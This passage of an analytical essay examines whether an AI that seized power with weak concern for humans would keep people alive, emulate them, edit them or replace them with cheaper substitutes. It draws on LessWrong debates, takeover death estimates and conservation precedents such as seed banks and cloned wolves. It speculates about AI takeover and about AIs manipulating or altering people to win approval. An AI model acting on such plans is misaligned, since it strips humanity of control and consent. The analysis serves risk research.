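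The example is weaker evidence about visitors who have something to gain. One answer to the LessWrong question *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* points out that people spend far more on acting against animals' wishes, for instance by eating them, than on protecting them. Most meat-eaters have a fair idea of what animals would want, even though animals can't tell them. An AI might gain much less from killing people than people gain from meat, but it would gain something.

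### Niceness and boundaries

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith tries to say what this kind of niceness consists of. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith notes that a classical utilitarian with enough power would also take people apart, because their atoms could produce more pleasure in another arrangement. Maximizing beauty or fun instead wouldn't save anyone, since living people are unlikely to be the best arrangement of their atoms by any such measure.

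Carlsmith thinks the important feature of niceness is its direct response to the preferences of the agents you are dealing with. If aliens don't want to die, a nice agent treats that in itself as a reason not to kill them. He discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society had something like factory farming. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't kill all the aliens as he escaped.

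Carlsmith doesn't think we should simply carry out everybody's preferences, because he thinks this view runs into trouble over sadists, paperclippers and possible people. The last problem matters for substitutes because if an AI counted the wishes of people who don't exist yet, the trillions of simulated people it could create would easily outweigh the eight billion now living. Niceness therefore protects living people only if it favours agents who already exist.

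Carlsmith also draws on the liberal idea that each person has a sphere that is their own business. He calls a wish about what others do inside their own sphere a "meddling preference". If Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who spent everything they had on paperclips, Carlsmith thinks Fridman should probably leave them mostly alone, even though Fridman likes fun much more than paperclips. An AI with this attitude wouldn't look for a better use of your atoms, because they belong to you.

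Carlsmith is describing human ethics. He leaves open whether AIs would share it, and doesn't claim that many kinds of agent would naturally arrive at it. Some people doubt that even humans have it. A commenter on Greenblatt's takeover notes imagined a planet of conscious paperclip-lovers whose ordinary morality required them to build a paperclip-maximising superintelligence and die, along with their children. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand violent intervention. Another commenter thought humans might well make the kind of swap that kindness is supposed to prevent, uploading a weaker alien species against its wishes because the same resources would then support vastly more aliens or humans.

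### Consent to uploading

Greenblatt applies the reply specifically to emulation. He thinks it would be fairly natural for an AI to follow a rule against uploading people without their consent if they consider uploading death, unless there is no better option. He adds that keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources.

Raemon, the LessWrong user who compiled the 2023 exchange in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, disagreed. Raemon thought it very unlikely that a slightly nice AI would want to preserve people exactly as they are, because few motives, even kind ones, seemed likely to lead to that. Raemon is probably right about exact preservation, but Greenblatt's rule requires less. It lets the AI move people into shelters, cure their diseases or boil the oceans, as long as it doesn't upload anyone who objects. Any motive that gives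 enough weight to people's objections would also prevent those uploads.

Raemon's other worry, about consent, is harder to answer. The AI could steer people into choosing between dying, living at some modest standard, and being uploaded with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people might choose uploading, but Raemon called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". Greenblatt agreed that some cases are messy, such as when someone is uploaded without consent but is totally fine with it after some reflection. An AI in a hurry could scan everyone first and ask the emulations afterwards, and most of them would probably say they were glad to be there.

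It also matters whether the AI averages people's views or considers each person's separately. Suppose it gives humans a weight of two billionths, and emulating everyone would save about one billionth of its resources. It keeps people in their bodies only if the discount is above about 0.5. If 40% of people regard emulation as death and the rest are happy with it, an AI that averages their views gets a discount of 0.4 and emulates everyone. An AI that considers each person separately emulates only the willing 60%, assuming each person in a body uses about the same share of resources.

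### Ways to satisfy a preference

Soares thought the more likely problem with a kind AI was that people would agree to each step and end up somewhere terrible, rather than that it would ignore a clear objection. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might endorse every change in a long series and arrive at a result they would have rejected at the start. His example was teenagers with foolish philosophies, some of whom would commit to them permanently if they could. He also asked how an AI would satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether it would let the baby grow up.

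An AI has to decide what counts as a person's preference before it can satisfy one. It could look at what people choose, what they say they want, or what they would want after careful thought. The *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* thread describes an extreme case where the AI goes by people's momentary desires. It might copy everyone's mental state at a single instant and fill the universe with these copies, frozen in bliss. A frozen copy needs no food or surroundings, so it would also be among the proposed substitutes that use the fewest resources.

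In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky give a longer list of things an AI might do with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want":

- It grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, with no safeguards, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, and all but the most careful ruin their own minds or lives with their wishes.
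- It builds a small world and fulfils people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with their wishes for love.
- It governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.
- It digitises everyone's brain and lets the first to master the simulated world rule it until the stars die out.

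Asking people first would work better in some of these cases than in others. Many people would object to having their brains digitised, so a kind AI would at least hesitate. But many would be delighted to be offered unlimited wishes, and might realise too late that their neighbours' wishes could harm them. Consulting people therefore seems to protect them better from replacement than from their own choices.

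The nematodes raise the separate problem of whom to consult. Ecologists estimate that the world's topsoil contains about 4 × 10^20 of them, or fifty billion per person. If an AI gave a millionth of its resources to existing weak agents and divided it equally among individuals, humans would together get about 2 parts in 10^17 of its resources, far too little to justify even a one-month delay for building shelters. Christiano's kindness needs some way to count people for more than worms, and he assumes one when he says that cows get only a small fraction of human concern.

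A participant in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* replied to Soares that someone worried about ruining the aliens by granting their wishes could just leave them alone. This would avoid most of the list, but an AI could leave people alone inside a computer. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, described the simplest version of pseudokindness as not interfering, which he pictured as treating people and their surroundings as a closed computation and letting it run indefinitely. He noted that a closed world can still destroy itself, as humanity may be about to do by building AI. An AI that was kind in this way might not object to moving people and their surroundings onto cheaper hardware.

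### Other preferences that bend the weak one

Soares next argued that an AI might have a better use for the resources it was willing to spend on people. He wouldn't pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish if the same money could help them develop until they learned the meaning of friendship, which he values more. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would sooner teach it about friendship than fulfil its desires. He was sceptical of the reply that humans could copy the alien civilisation and do both.

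This differs from the cheapest-satisfier argument because the AI saves no resources by changing people into a version it prefers. The AI would also prefer Habryka's superstimulus human to real people, but in Soares's example it starts with someone who already exists and changes them.

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It compares an AI that cared slightly about humans to conservationists who would edit the nature they preserve. If they could, they might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or make larvae that tunnel through living flesh use an anaesthetic. They sincerely want to preserve nature, but they also dislike pain.

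One participant in the 2023 thread argued that respect for weak agents can last, and claimed to feel a moral obligation to respect the "artistic intent of bacterial genomes". On this view, all bacteria should survive but go vegan, eating food equivalent to what they ate before. This was unintentionally an example of respect that would change how others live without consulting them.

People, unlike bacteria and larvae, can say that they don't want to be edited. Christiano's reply is strongest here, but their objection still has to outweigh the AI's reason for editing them. If the AI gives a weight of one billionth to people's wish to stay as they are and ten billionths to having them more obedient, it will make them more obedient. Real people need very few resources, but that doesn't protect them from being edited, because the edited people would need just as few.

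Another participant asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its motivation to protecting weak agents wouldn't also devote a trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising arbitrary power. The participant said that, for selfish reasons, they might prefer the AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was disputing only the claim that it wouldn't care what happened to them.

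People may be unwilling to change some of the things they care about. An answer in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes a person who loves their country's culture and gains the power to change any part of it. They would probably change a great deal, and others who loved the original might find the result abhorrent. But most people wouldn't take their friends apart and reassemble them to suit their own tastes.

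The writer thinks friends are an exception because people had to learn how to care for one another. Over thousands of years, people who were cared for badly pushed back, and they had enough power to make their carers listen. A medieval person with the powers of a superintelligence would probably make their loved ones miserable. No known way of training an AI gives humans as much influence over how it cares for them, and after a takeover they would have even less. This history is speculative, but asking people what they want does have a weakness. The carer can misunderstand the answer, and somebody then has to be able to correct the mistake.

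### Whether the concern would survive reflection

Habryka thought it possible but unlikely that an AI of roughly human ability would care about the wishes of existing beings. He expected this concern to break down once the AI became much more powerful and examined its own ideas. He thought his own concern might break down too, because on reflection he might find it kinder not to give special consideration to whoever happened to be alive in 2022. He also wasn't sure what it means for a rat to want something, so his concern for rats could turn into concern for some ideal rat unlike any real one. An AI might be just as unsure what it means for a human to want something.

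He compared this to how people stopped caring about the gods in the sky and the spirits that make plants grow. They stopped because they no longer believed the idea described anything real, not because they became harsher towards the spirits. He suspects that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" will look just as confused to a mind that understands the world better. The comparison is less worrying than it sounds, because people lost interest in the spirits after deciding that there weren't any. A person who doesn't want to die would still be real, even though a superintelligence might describe them in very different terms.

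Christiano thought Habryka was describing impartiality between existing and possible people, which is common among utilitarians and very rare elsewhere. He doubted that humans who reflected for a long time would give up 99% of their kindness to existing agents. Habryka replied that he expected kindness itself to turn out to mean something different from protecting the people who happen to exist, and that he wasn't weighing kindness against something else.

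Greenblatt found it implausible that humans would choose, on reflection, to end human life and use the resources for something else. He could imagine wanting to end copies of himself to free up resources, but partly because he would agree to it. He would probably still want to keep alive anyone who preferred to go on existing. He added that people will make commitments before they finish reflecting, so preferences they would drop on reflection could still affect what happens. Habryka answered that nobody, including Greenblatt, knows how they would care about others after that much thought.

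An AI may not have to settle what kindness means to avoid killing people. One commenter gave the example of helping fish. You might care about how good the fish feel, whether they live somewhere like their natural habitat, or how little anyone interferes with them, and some option is probably better than killing them on all three counts. This is a good argument against simply wiping people out, but a weaker one against replacing them. A simulated pond of contented new fish could do very well on the first two counts, and only the third, avoiding interference, clearly protects the existing fish.

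Habryka also replied to people who expected a kind AI to steer its reflection away from anything it found horrifying. He said the change could horrify the people watching without horrifying the AI. His example was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, where many people have come to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter. They weren't horrified by the reasoning that led them there, though he is.

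So an AI can guard against a change only if it can foresee the result and already dislikes it. An AI that strongly disliked the idea of replacing people could rule that out before it examined anything else, but one with a vaguer goodwill towards humans would have less basis for doing so.

### Kept alive but changed

The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit its preferences instead of killing them. He thought preferences about existing agents might be a common result of the haphazard process that gives minds their drives, and that this could plausibly support a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He was still unsure what he would conclude. In 2025 he told Greenblatt that any weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't satisfy them best.

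His concession makes replacement slightly less likely without making the future much better. The warped humans would have lived through the takeover, so they would pass a test that excludes invented people and most simulations, but they could still end up with minds they would never have agreed to.

Nobody in the exchange gave a good reason to think that an AI with Christiano's kind of care would replace people who objected, as long as it kept that care, had the resources to act on it and wanted nothing else more. The rest of the dispute is about how likely an AI is to have such care and meet those conditions. Soares found it plausible that many minds would grant weaker agents' wishes within some budget, but he was much more sceptical that they would "do right by them" as a decent person would. Christiano thought this kind of decency was less special than Soares supposed, but both were generalising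 from humans.

Developers currently train chatbots by rewarding answers that people approve of. This could teach an AI to find out what people want and respect it, or it could teach the AI to want approval itself. An AI that wanted approval could get it from people it had persuaded, people it had altered, or simulated people it had designed to approve.

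## Seed banks, frozen zoos and captive breeding as precedents

Most people would rather that tigers and rare frogs didn't die out, but they wouldn't give up much to prevent it. This is something like the weak preference that the hopeful side expects in an AI, and people also have plenty of other uses for the land. If the cheapest-satisfier argument holds for agents in general, we would expect humans to freeze some cells, keep a few animals in pens and turn the forests over to soya.

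### Seeds and frozen cells

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault keeps seeds, mostly from crops, at −18°C inside an Arctic mountain. In June 2026 it held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). By the vault's own count, its collection includes more than 6,500 species. Depositors store seeds there for free. Norway built the vault for about US$9 million, or roughly $6 for each sample now inside, and later spent more than that on upgrades.

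A frozen sample keeps a variety's genes but not the soil, the pollinators or the farmers who knew when to plant it. Even frozen seeds slowly die, so somebody has to grow fresh ones every few decades.

Depositors use the Svalbard vault to back up their seed collections, not to replace them. NordGen, the Nordic gene bank that operates the vault, describes the samples as duplicates for backup storage in *The Seed Vault opened for its 70th seed deposit*. When war cut researchers off from their gene bank near Aleppo, they withdrew seeds from Svalbard, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent new duplicates back.

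The animal equivalent is the Frozen Zoo, which the pathologist Kurt Benirschke founded in 1975. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance stores living cells there from over 11,500 animals of 1,337 species, almost twice as many animals as live in its two parks. Marlys Houck, the curator, told NBC San Diego that most of the animals have died, and that staff can collect living cells a day or two after a death. The cells preserve an animal's genome but nothing it learned. Cloning an animal from them also requires a living female of the same or a related species to carry the pregnancy.

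Freezing is cheap by the standards of conservation. *Modelling Genetic Benefits and Financial Costs of Integrating Biobanking* (Howell, Johnston and colleagues, 2022) estimates that freezing koala sperm would cost an Australian zoo or wildlife hospital about A$187,000 in the first year and A$47,000 a year after that. By its figures, A$47,000 would cover the first year of keeping just two live koalas.

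### Species that survive only in captivity

Some species have nothing left except their substitute home. Smith, Abeli and colleagues, in *Extinct in the Wild*, counted 96 species that since 1950 had survived only in zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens or seed banks. Twelve of them have wild populations again, including the European bison, and 11 have died out completely. (Mongabay (2023) gives a total of 95 in its report on the study.)

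Many of the survivors are in poor shape. Of 30 animal species with usable records, half have fewer than 500 individuals. Small populations lose genetic variety, and large ones adapt to captivity, which makes them less suited to release. Breeders took the Socorro dove from its Mexican island in 1925, and almost a century later the Zoological Society of London put its population at 162 birds. North American zoos have breeding plans for many species, but one analysis found that they carried out only 20% of the recommendations to breed particular animals.

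Seed banks hold only 11 of the 39 plant species that Smith and colleagues consider genuinely extinct in the wild, although about nine in ten of the 39 probably have seeds that would survive drying and storage. Freezing seeds is about as cheap as preservation gets, yet nobody has done it for most of these plants. The argument's fourth premise is that the agent notices the cheaper option and chooses it. Humans often fail to do this, though a superintelligence would presumably be better organised.

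Captive breeding has returned the California condor to the wild. By 1987 only 27 birds remained, all of them in captivity after biologists caught the last wild one. Some conservationists, including David Brower, the founder of Friends of the Earth, had opposed the capture because they believed that much of what makes a condor is the place where it lives. Breeders have since raised the population to more than 500 birds, most of which now live in the wild. The programme has cost tens of millions of dollars. The birds still swallow lead from hunters' bullets, so staff keep recapturing them for treatment. When keepers treated the captured condors for parasites, they probably wiped out a species of louse that lived on no other bird.

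A captive population can also fail and weaken the wild one. Dolman, Collar and colleagues (2015), in *Ark or park*, warn that captive breeding may reduce the motivation and money for protecting animals where they live. They modelled a programme for the great Indian bustard, a large and very rare grassland bird. When they used the full range of performance seen in real programmes, the captive birds had a 73% to 88% chance of dying out. With above-average performance, the chance was still 23% to 51%. In the model, protecting the birds' habitat gradually over ten years produced more free-living adults within 35 years if people left the eggs in the wild than if they took them for captive breeding.

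### Comparing the costs

For large mammals, keeping animals in captivity usually costs more than protecting them in the wild. Across nine groups that include rhinos and gorillas, populations in well-protected reserves grow about as fast as those in established breeding programmes, at a lower cost per animal. A zoo has to provide a rhino with housing and veterinary care, as well as the food it would find for itself in the wild. Someone who wanted to keep rhinos in existence as cheaply as possible would therefore pay for rangers to protect them in reserves.

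Zoos come out cheaper than habitat protection for a different set of species. In 2015 Dalia Conde and colleagues estimated the cost of protecting 841 endangered vertebrates, each confined to a single site. CPSG, a group of conservation planners, reports that protecting and managing their habitats would cost about US$1.3 million per species a year, or roughly US$1.1 billion in total. The University of Southern Denmark's *These 15 species have the lowest chances for survival* (2015) puts the cost of managing them in zoos at US$160 million a year. If that covers all 841, it is about US$190,000 per species, a seventh of the cost of habitat protection.

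Size explains part of the difference. Funk, Conde and colleagues (2017) note in *Meeting the Aichi targets* that 63% of these species are frogs, toads and salamanders, and that most of the mammals and birds weigh less than a kilogram. A zoo can keep many frogs in one room. Protecting a site protects every species on it, but managing all the sites would still cost about US$791 million a year, around five times the zoo figure.

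The two comparisons also include different costs. The large-mammal comparison uses reserve budgets, which cover rangers and vehicles but not what a farmer would have earned from the land. Funk and colleagues' estimates include land purchase and lost income. Rhino habitat looks inexpensive partly because somebody has already decided not to use it for anything else. An AI that wanted the Earth for industry would count that opportunity cost, so the rhinos are a less reassuring precedent than they seem.

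Conde's team called for protecting the frogs' habitat and keeping zoo populations as insurance, although zoo populations alone would cost much less. In the model's terms, they heavily discounted the value of a frog that exists only in a tank.

### Seventeen koalas

Howell and colleagues' koala work comes close to the test suggested earlier for a learned concept, in which an experimenter fixes the score and searches for the cheapest thing that reaches it. Their score was the share of a wild population's genetic variety that a captive colony would still have after 100 years. In a closed colony, the share left after t generations is

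(1 − 1/(2N))^t

where N is the effective population size, typically about 30% of the number of animals in captivity. Keeping 90% over 14 generations requires N = 67, which means 223 live koalas and A$73 million over the century.

The team then supposed that keepers could fertilise the females in every generation with frozen sperm from the original males. The loss could then not exceed 1/(2N) over any number of generations, where N is now the number of original males. With five original males, the colony keeps 90% and needs only 17 koalas and A$10.6 million.

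| Genetic variety kept for 100 years | Live koalas only | With frozen sperm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 223 koalas, A$73 million | 17 koalas, A$10.6 million |
| 95% | 457 koalas, A$149 million | 33 koalas, A$16 million |
| 99% | 2,323 koalas, A$760 million | 167 koalas, A$59.6 million |

These modelled figures assume that every insemination succeeds, which no koala breeder can manage yet. The model also leaves out what koalas learn from one another and the microbes they need. Howell and colleagues want genetic variety so that koalas can be released into forests. An AI that valued the variety for itself would keep the colony and the freezer but release no koalas. The formula isn't specific to koalas, so an AI that wanted to keep 90% of human genetic variety could do it with a group of people about the size of the koala colony.

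### What people spend

The Paulson Institute estimated in 2020 that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on protecting nature in 2019, and would need to spend $722 billion to $967 billion a year by 2030. Actual spending was about 0.15% of the world's economic output, and the amount needed was around 1%. In 2003 the conservation scientist Andrew Balmford had already estimated that rich countries' spending on land reserves was about a third of what was needed.

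So humanity already gives nature well over a thousand times the millionth that Christiano had in mind, and species still die out. The most hopeful explanation is that keeping all of nature would take a noticeable share of everything we produce, whereas Greenblatt puts the share an AI would need to preserve the Earth at less than a billionth. On this view, species die out because we care about them too little to give up what saving them would take, and humans have seldom been able to preserve something with as small a share of their resources as a superintelligence would need to preserve us.

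The single-site species make that harder to believe. Protecting one of them would take about 0.000002% of the world's output, and protecting all 841 about 0.0015%. Yet Funk and colleagues report that only half of the sites have legal protection. The others go unprotected because most people have never heard of these species and each government can leave the cost to another, not because anyone decided they weren't worth the money. A single AI would certainly know about humans, and it would have no one else to leave the cost to. But evidently a mildly concerned agent won't always pay even a very small cost.

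### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in open ponds of waste oil. Some read that the measure would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and put a price on that image, which is the same whatever the number of birds.

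Taken literally, the answers mean that a hundred times as many birds are worth only 10% more, as if value grew in proportion to the number raised to the power 0.02. By the same rule, 8,000 people are worth about three-quarters as much as eight billion. An AI that cared in this way could preserve most of what it valued by keeping a small town of real humans, without simulating anyone.

If the town preserves three-quarters of the value, the discount in the earlier model is 0.25. Suppose, as before, that keeping everyone alive would take a billionth of the AI's resources and keeping the town would take almost none. An AI that gave humans a weight of two billionths would keep only the town, because everyone else would add half a billionth of value but use a billionth of its resources. At a weight of twenty billionths, it would keep everybody. An AI whose concern depends very little on the number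 of people can therefore still keep the whole population if doing so takes a small enough share of its resources.

The survey calls for caution because Exxon paid for it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when such surveys could help decide how much a polluter owed. The questionnaire also listed the share of all the birds that was at stake, as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Someone who cared about the survival of the flocks could sensibly have given much the same answer to all three.

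The economist Richard Carson later reviewed other tests and found that in most of them people offered more money for more of something. Desvousges and two co-authors replied in 2012 that few studies had tested whether people offered enough extra money, rather than just more. Human concern for animals probably grows with their numbers, but much more slowly. The survey is poor evidence about AI systems, whose concern may not follow this pattern.

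### The dire wolf and the ferret

In April 2025 the Texas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out in the Americas about 12,000 years ago. Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to 'De-extinct' Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* describes how scientists edited the DNA in grey wolf cells, moved the nuclei into dogs' eggs and implanted the embryos in dogs, which gave birth to three pups. Colossal made 20 edits in 14 genes, guided by dire wolf DNA from a tooth and an ear bone.

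The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main list of threatened species, has a Canid Specialist Group for wolves, foxes and other wild dogs. In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), the group denies that Colossal's pups are dire wolves. Dire wolves and grey wolves differ in thousands of genes, and Colossal changed a handful. The group saw no evidence that the pups look different from grey wolves in the relevant ways, and no one knows how dire wolves behaved. Dire wolves' prey included mammoths and giant ground sloths, which are extinct, and grey wolves now occupy the dire wolves' place in the ecosystem. The group also doesn't accept the pups as a proxy for dire wolves under the IUCN's guidelines.

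In a document defending the project, Colossal calls the animals "proxy dire wolves" and accepts that they will inevitably differ significantly from the original species. The company agrees that grey wolves now fill the dire wolf's ecological role and has no plans to release the pups. It argues that the benefit is the technology, which has also produced four clones of the critically endangered red wolf. It also says the money came from investors, not from existing wolf recovery budgets.

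Much of the disagreement is about how to define a species. Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reports that Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, said the company defines a species by its appearance. Most scientists instead ask which animals can interbreed and have fertile offspring. Shapiro has also acknowledged that the pups are grey wolves. Twenty well-chosen edits might be enough to meet Colossal's definition, but meeting the more common one would require far more.

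Colossal's definition is one its technology had some chance of meeting. An AI might do something similar without intending to cheat. If its concept of "human" were vague, and the strict reading took many more resources than the loose one, it might settle on the loose one. A substitute that didn't count as human when the AI took power could then count later.

The specialists' larger worry is that people who believe they can reverse extinction will do less to prevent it. The Next Web's *Return of the dire wolf?* (2025) raises the same concern. The US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, soon provided an example when he told his staff that anyone anguished about losing a species could now bring it back, and suggested calling Colossal. The University of Sydney (2025) pointed out that while the company was spending millions on its dire wolf proxy, Spain voted to end a ban on hunting living wolves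 in the north of the country.

For the black-footed ferret, a copy helped the original. Biologists built a captive programme from the last 18 wild ferrets, and inbreeding later caused reproductive problems. Howell and colleagues report that learning how to restore lost genes with frozen sperm cost about US$4.2 million in research. Scientists also cloned a ferret from cells that the Frozen Zoo had stored since the 1980s. The clone carried genes that no living ferret had, so her descendants can increase the population's genetic diversity. San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance says that its cells have also produced two Przewalski's horses for the same purpose.

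Nobody disputes that the clone is a black-footed ferret, although her mitochondria, which supply her cells with energy, came from a domestic ferret's egg. She also joined other ferrets, and the programme has released thousands of them into the wild. Cloning did not bring back the dead ferret whose cells the scientists used. The people involved wanted black-footed ferrets to continue, and it made no difference to that aim which ferrets they were. Conservationists mostly care about wild animals in this way, de dicto, and will poison the rats on an island to save its seabirds.

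### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Humans spend most of their conservation money on animals in the wild. *Evaluating the Contribution of North American Zoos and Aquariums* reports that zoos spent $9.6 million a year on 74 species that US law lists as endangered or threatened, mostly on captive populations kept as insurance against extinction. Federal agencies spent $146.4 million a year on the same species. Some of the federal money paid for captive breeding, but *Evolving conservation* describes moving animals into captivity as usually a last resort in the United States. This is evidence against the idea that weak concern always leads to the cheapest option.

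However, people benefit from wild nature. Balmford, Bruner and colleagues estimated in *Economic reasons for conserving wild nature* that a worldwide programme to conserve what remains of it would bring benefits worth at least 100 times its cost. These benefits include clean water and flood protection, which seeds in a vault can't supply. A superintelligence wouldn't get benefits like these from humans. If much of our spending on the wild is for our own benefit, it is weaker evidence of how we treat creatures we merely like.

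Humans also reject substitutes partly because the available ones are bad. A frozen cell isn't a living rhino, and a colony of 162 doves may not last. So we don't know whether people would farm the Amazon if they could keep a perfect copy of the rainforest, including every insect, in a warehouse. An AI that could make convincing humans would face a similar choice.

Salmon are one case where people did have a workable substitute. When the US government built the Grand Coulee Dam across the Columbia River, it cut salmon off from the upper river and built hatcheries to make up for the loss. The hatcheries produced fish that people could catch and eat, and for decades officials accepted them as a replacement for wild runs. Biologists later found that hatchery salmon often did worse in the wild and could weaken wild populations by breeding with them. In 2001 a federal judge ruled that the government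 couldn't protect wild coho salmon on the Oregon coast while excluding hatchery fish that it had placed in the same population group. Replacing wild salmon with hatchery fish is the closest human precedent for the choice that the cheapest-satisfier argument predicts, because the people who made the decision cared more about having fish than about keeping those particular wild salmon.

Finally, animals can't tell us whether they object to any of this, whereas an AI could at least ask people. When only about 45 ʻakikiki, a Hawaiian honeycreeper, were left in the wild, conservationists considered taking them into captivity. Smith and colleagues say the choice of where to keep them had to take account of Native Hawaiians' wish that the birds stay in Hawaii, but nobody could ask the birds themselves.

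People have objected to conservationists' plans before, with mixed results. The Batwa had lived in Uganda's forests for generations and could say that they wanted to stay, but in 1991 the government evicted them from forests it was making into national parks, partly to protect mountain gorillas.

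## Whether survival in substitute form would be a catastrophe

The Batwa survived their eviction as a people, but they lost their forests, and a count of the dead would miss most of that harm. Counting deaths would also be a poor way to compare the things an AI might do with humanity. If an AI scanned every brain and ran a happy emulation of each person, some people would say that nobody had died and others that eight billion had. If it kept everyone in a comfortable reserve forever, nobody would die early, but humanity would never do most of what it might have done.

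The table applies five tests to six outcomes. It uses Greenblatt's definition of death and counts humanity as continuing only if later people descend in some way from those alive now.

| Outcome | Do people now alive die? | Does humanity continue? | Is anyone conscious? | Are the lives good? | Is the long-run future lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of people who want it | No | Yes | Disputed | They could be | Nearly all of it |
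| Emulation without consent | Yes, unless they would accept it on reflection | Only through those who would accept it | Disputed | They could be | Nearly all of it |
| Scans that nobody ever runs | Yes | No | No | There are no lives | All of it |
| New simulated people | Yes, if the AI lets them die | No | Disputed | Depends on the design | Depends on whether the new people count |
| Altered or simplified people | Yes, if the change is drastic and unwanted | Arguably | Yes, if they keep living brains | Perhaps only by the AI's standard | Nearly all of it |
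| Shelters or a small reserve | No | Yes | Yes | They could be | Nearly all of it |

The last column barely changes because the AI keeps nearly all the resources in every row.

### What counts as death

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts drastic alteration without informed consent as death, for example if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. A smaller change also counts if the person would consider it as bad as death. So does emulation without consent, unless the person would be fine with it on reflection.

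A person might not be fine with being replaced by a substitute because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards, so whether they died can depend on later events. Suppose an AI scans Jack without asking him. Jack survived if his emulation has a good life and is content, but he died if the AI makes the emulation miserable, even though the scan was the same in both cases.

Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He excludes cases where well-informed humans choose to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. Oddly, the time limit means that an AI that kept people in a reserve for 400 years and then killed them wouldn't have caused extinction.

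He uses these definitions when he estimates that, in a takeover, about half of all people die in expectation and the chance of extinction is 25%. Most of the danger comes from industry, which he thinks has a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. AIs that want people dead or drastically changed add another 4% chance of extinction, and killing during the takeover itself adds about 5%, for a total of roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds about 26% of humanity and brings the expected deaths to half.

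These estimates could change a lot under another definition of death. Suppose, for illustration, that one takeover in ten ends with an AI emulating everyone without asking, and that half of those people would accept it on reflection. Those takeovers would add 5 percentage points to Greenblatt's expected deaths. They would add 10 points for someone who thinks emulation always kills, and none for someone who thinks it never does.

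Soares thinks most people would use a stricter definition than Greenblatt's. He told Christiano in 2023 that most people he met doubted that an upload would be them. He expected them to call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and an AI later ran stored copies of their brains.

### Scans in storage

Soares also suggested that whoever ran such a copy might alter it beyond recognition, keep it in an alien zoo, or give it a lovely future because some distant benefactor had paid for one. The benefactor could be an alien civilisation that the AI met while spreading through other galaxies, and that pitied species that had lost control of their machines. Another participant in the exchange liked to tell people that they might be "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later", and thought this conveyed about the right mixture of hope, fear and uncertainty.

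Even a slim chance of such a sale gives an AI a reason to keep the scans, because storing them takes almost no resources. But the AI wouldn't need to run them before a sale to benefit from that chance, and the buyer would determine the quality of any life that followed.

People who pay to have their bodies frozen after death are already betting on a similar kind of survival. In the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post that expects AIs to let humanity live on with very little of the universe, one reader rejected that bet because they cared only about their own first-person experience continuing. They thought a restored copy would be more like a twin brother who had split off unusually late. Another commenter replied that nobody can literally revive a frozen brain, and that what matters is whether a superintelligence could work out the mind from the atoms that remain.

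Even if that answer is right, it only helps people whose scans somebody eventually runs. If an AI stores a scan forever and nobody runs it, the person is no better off than if the AI had erased it.

In a survey described in Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, neuroscientists gave a median probability of about 40% that a whole brain could be emulated from preserved tissue, though their answers varied widely. They were estimating whether emulation could work, so someone could answer 100% and still think the result would be a different person. An AI could also avoid much of the damage from dying and preservation by scanning living brains.

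*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a plan in which the AI would keep even less: no scans, only human genetic data and an archive of the internet. When it was convenient, the AI would raise new humans in a fake society, with AIs playing the adults. The author accepts that this would kill everyone now alive, but still thinks it would preserve the future of humanity. On Greenblatt's definition it would probably be extinction, since the new people wouldn't really come from anyone living.

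### What philosophers and the public think

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 professional philosophers in 2020 (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). They asked whether a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain. They also asked about Parfit's teletransporter, which rebuilds the traveller from new matter.

| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
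| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

Uploading and teletransportation both destroy the original brain, but the teletransporter makes a new living one. The share who answered "death" was 14 percentage points higher for uploading, so some philosophers seem to object to the computer and not just to the copying. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the uploading question. Only 23% of the invited philosophers finished the survey, and most of those who did worked in the English-speaking analytic tradition.

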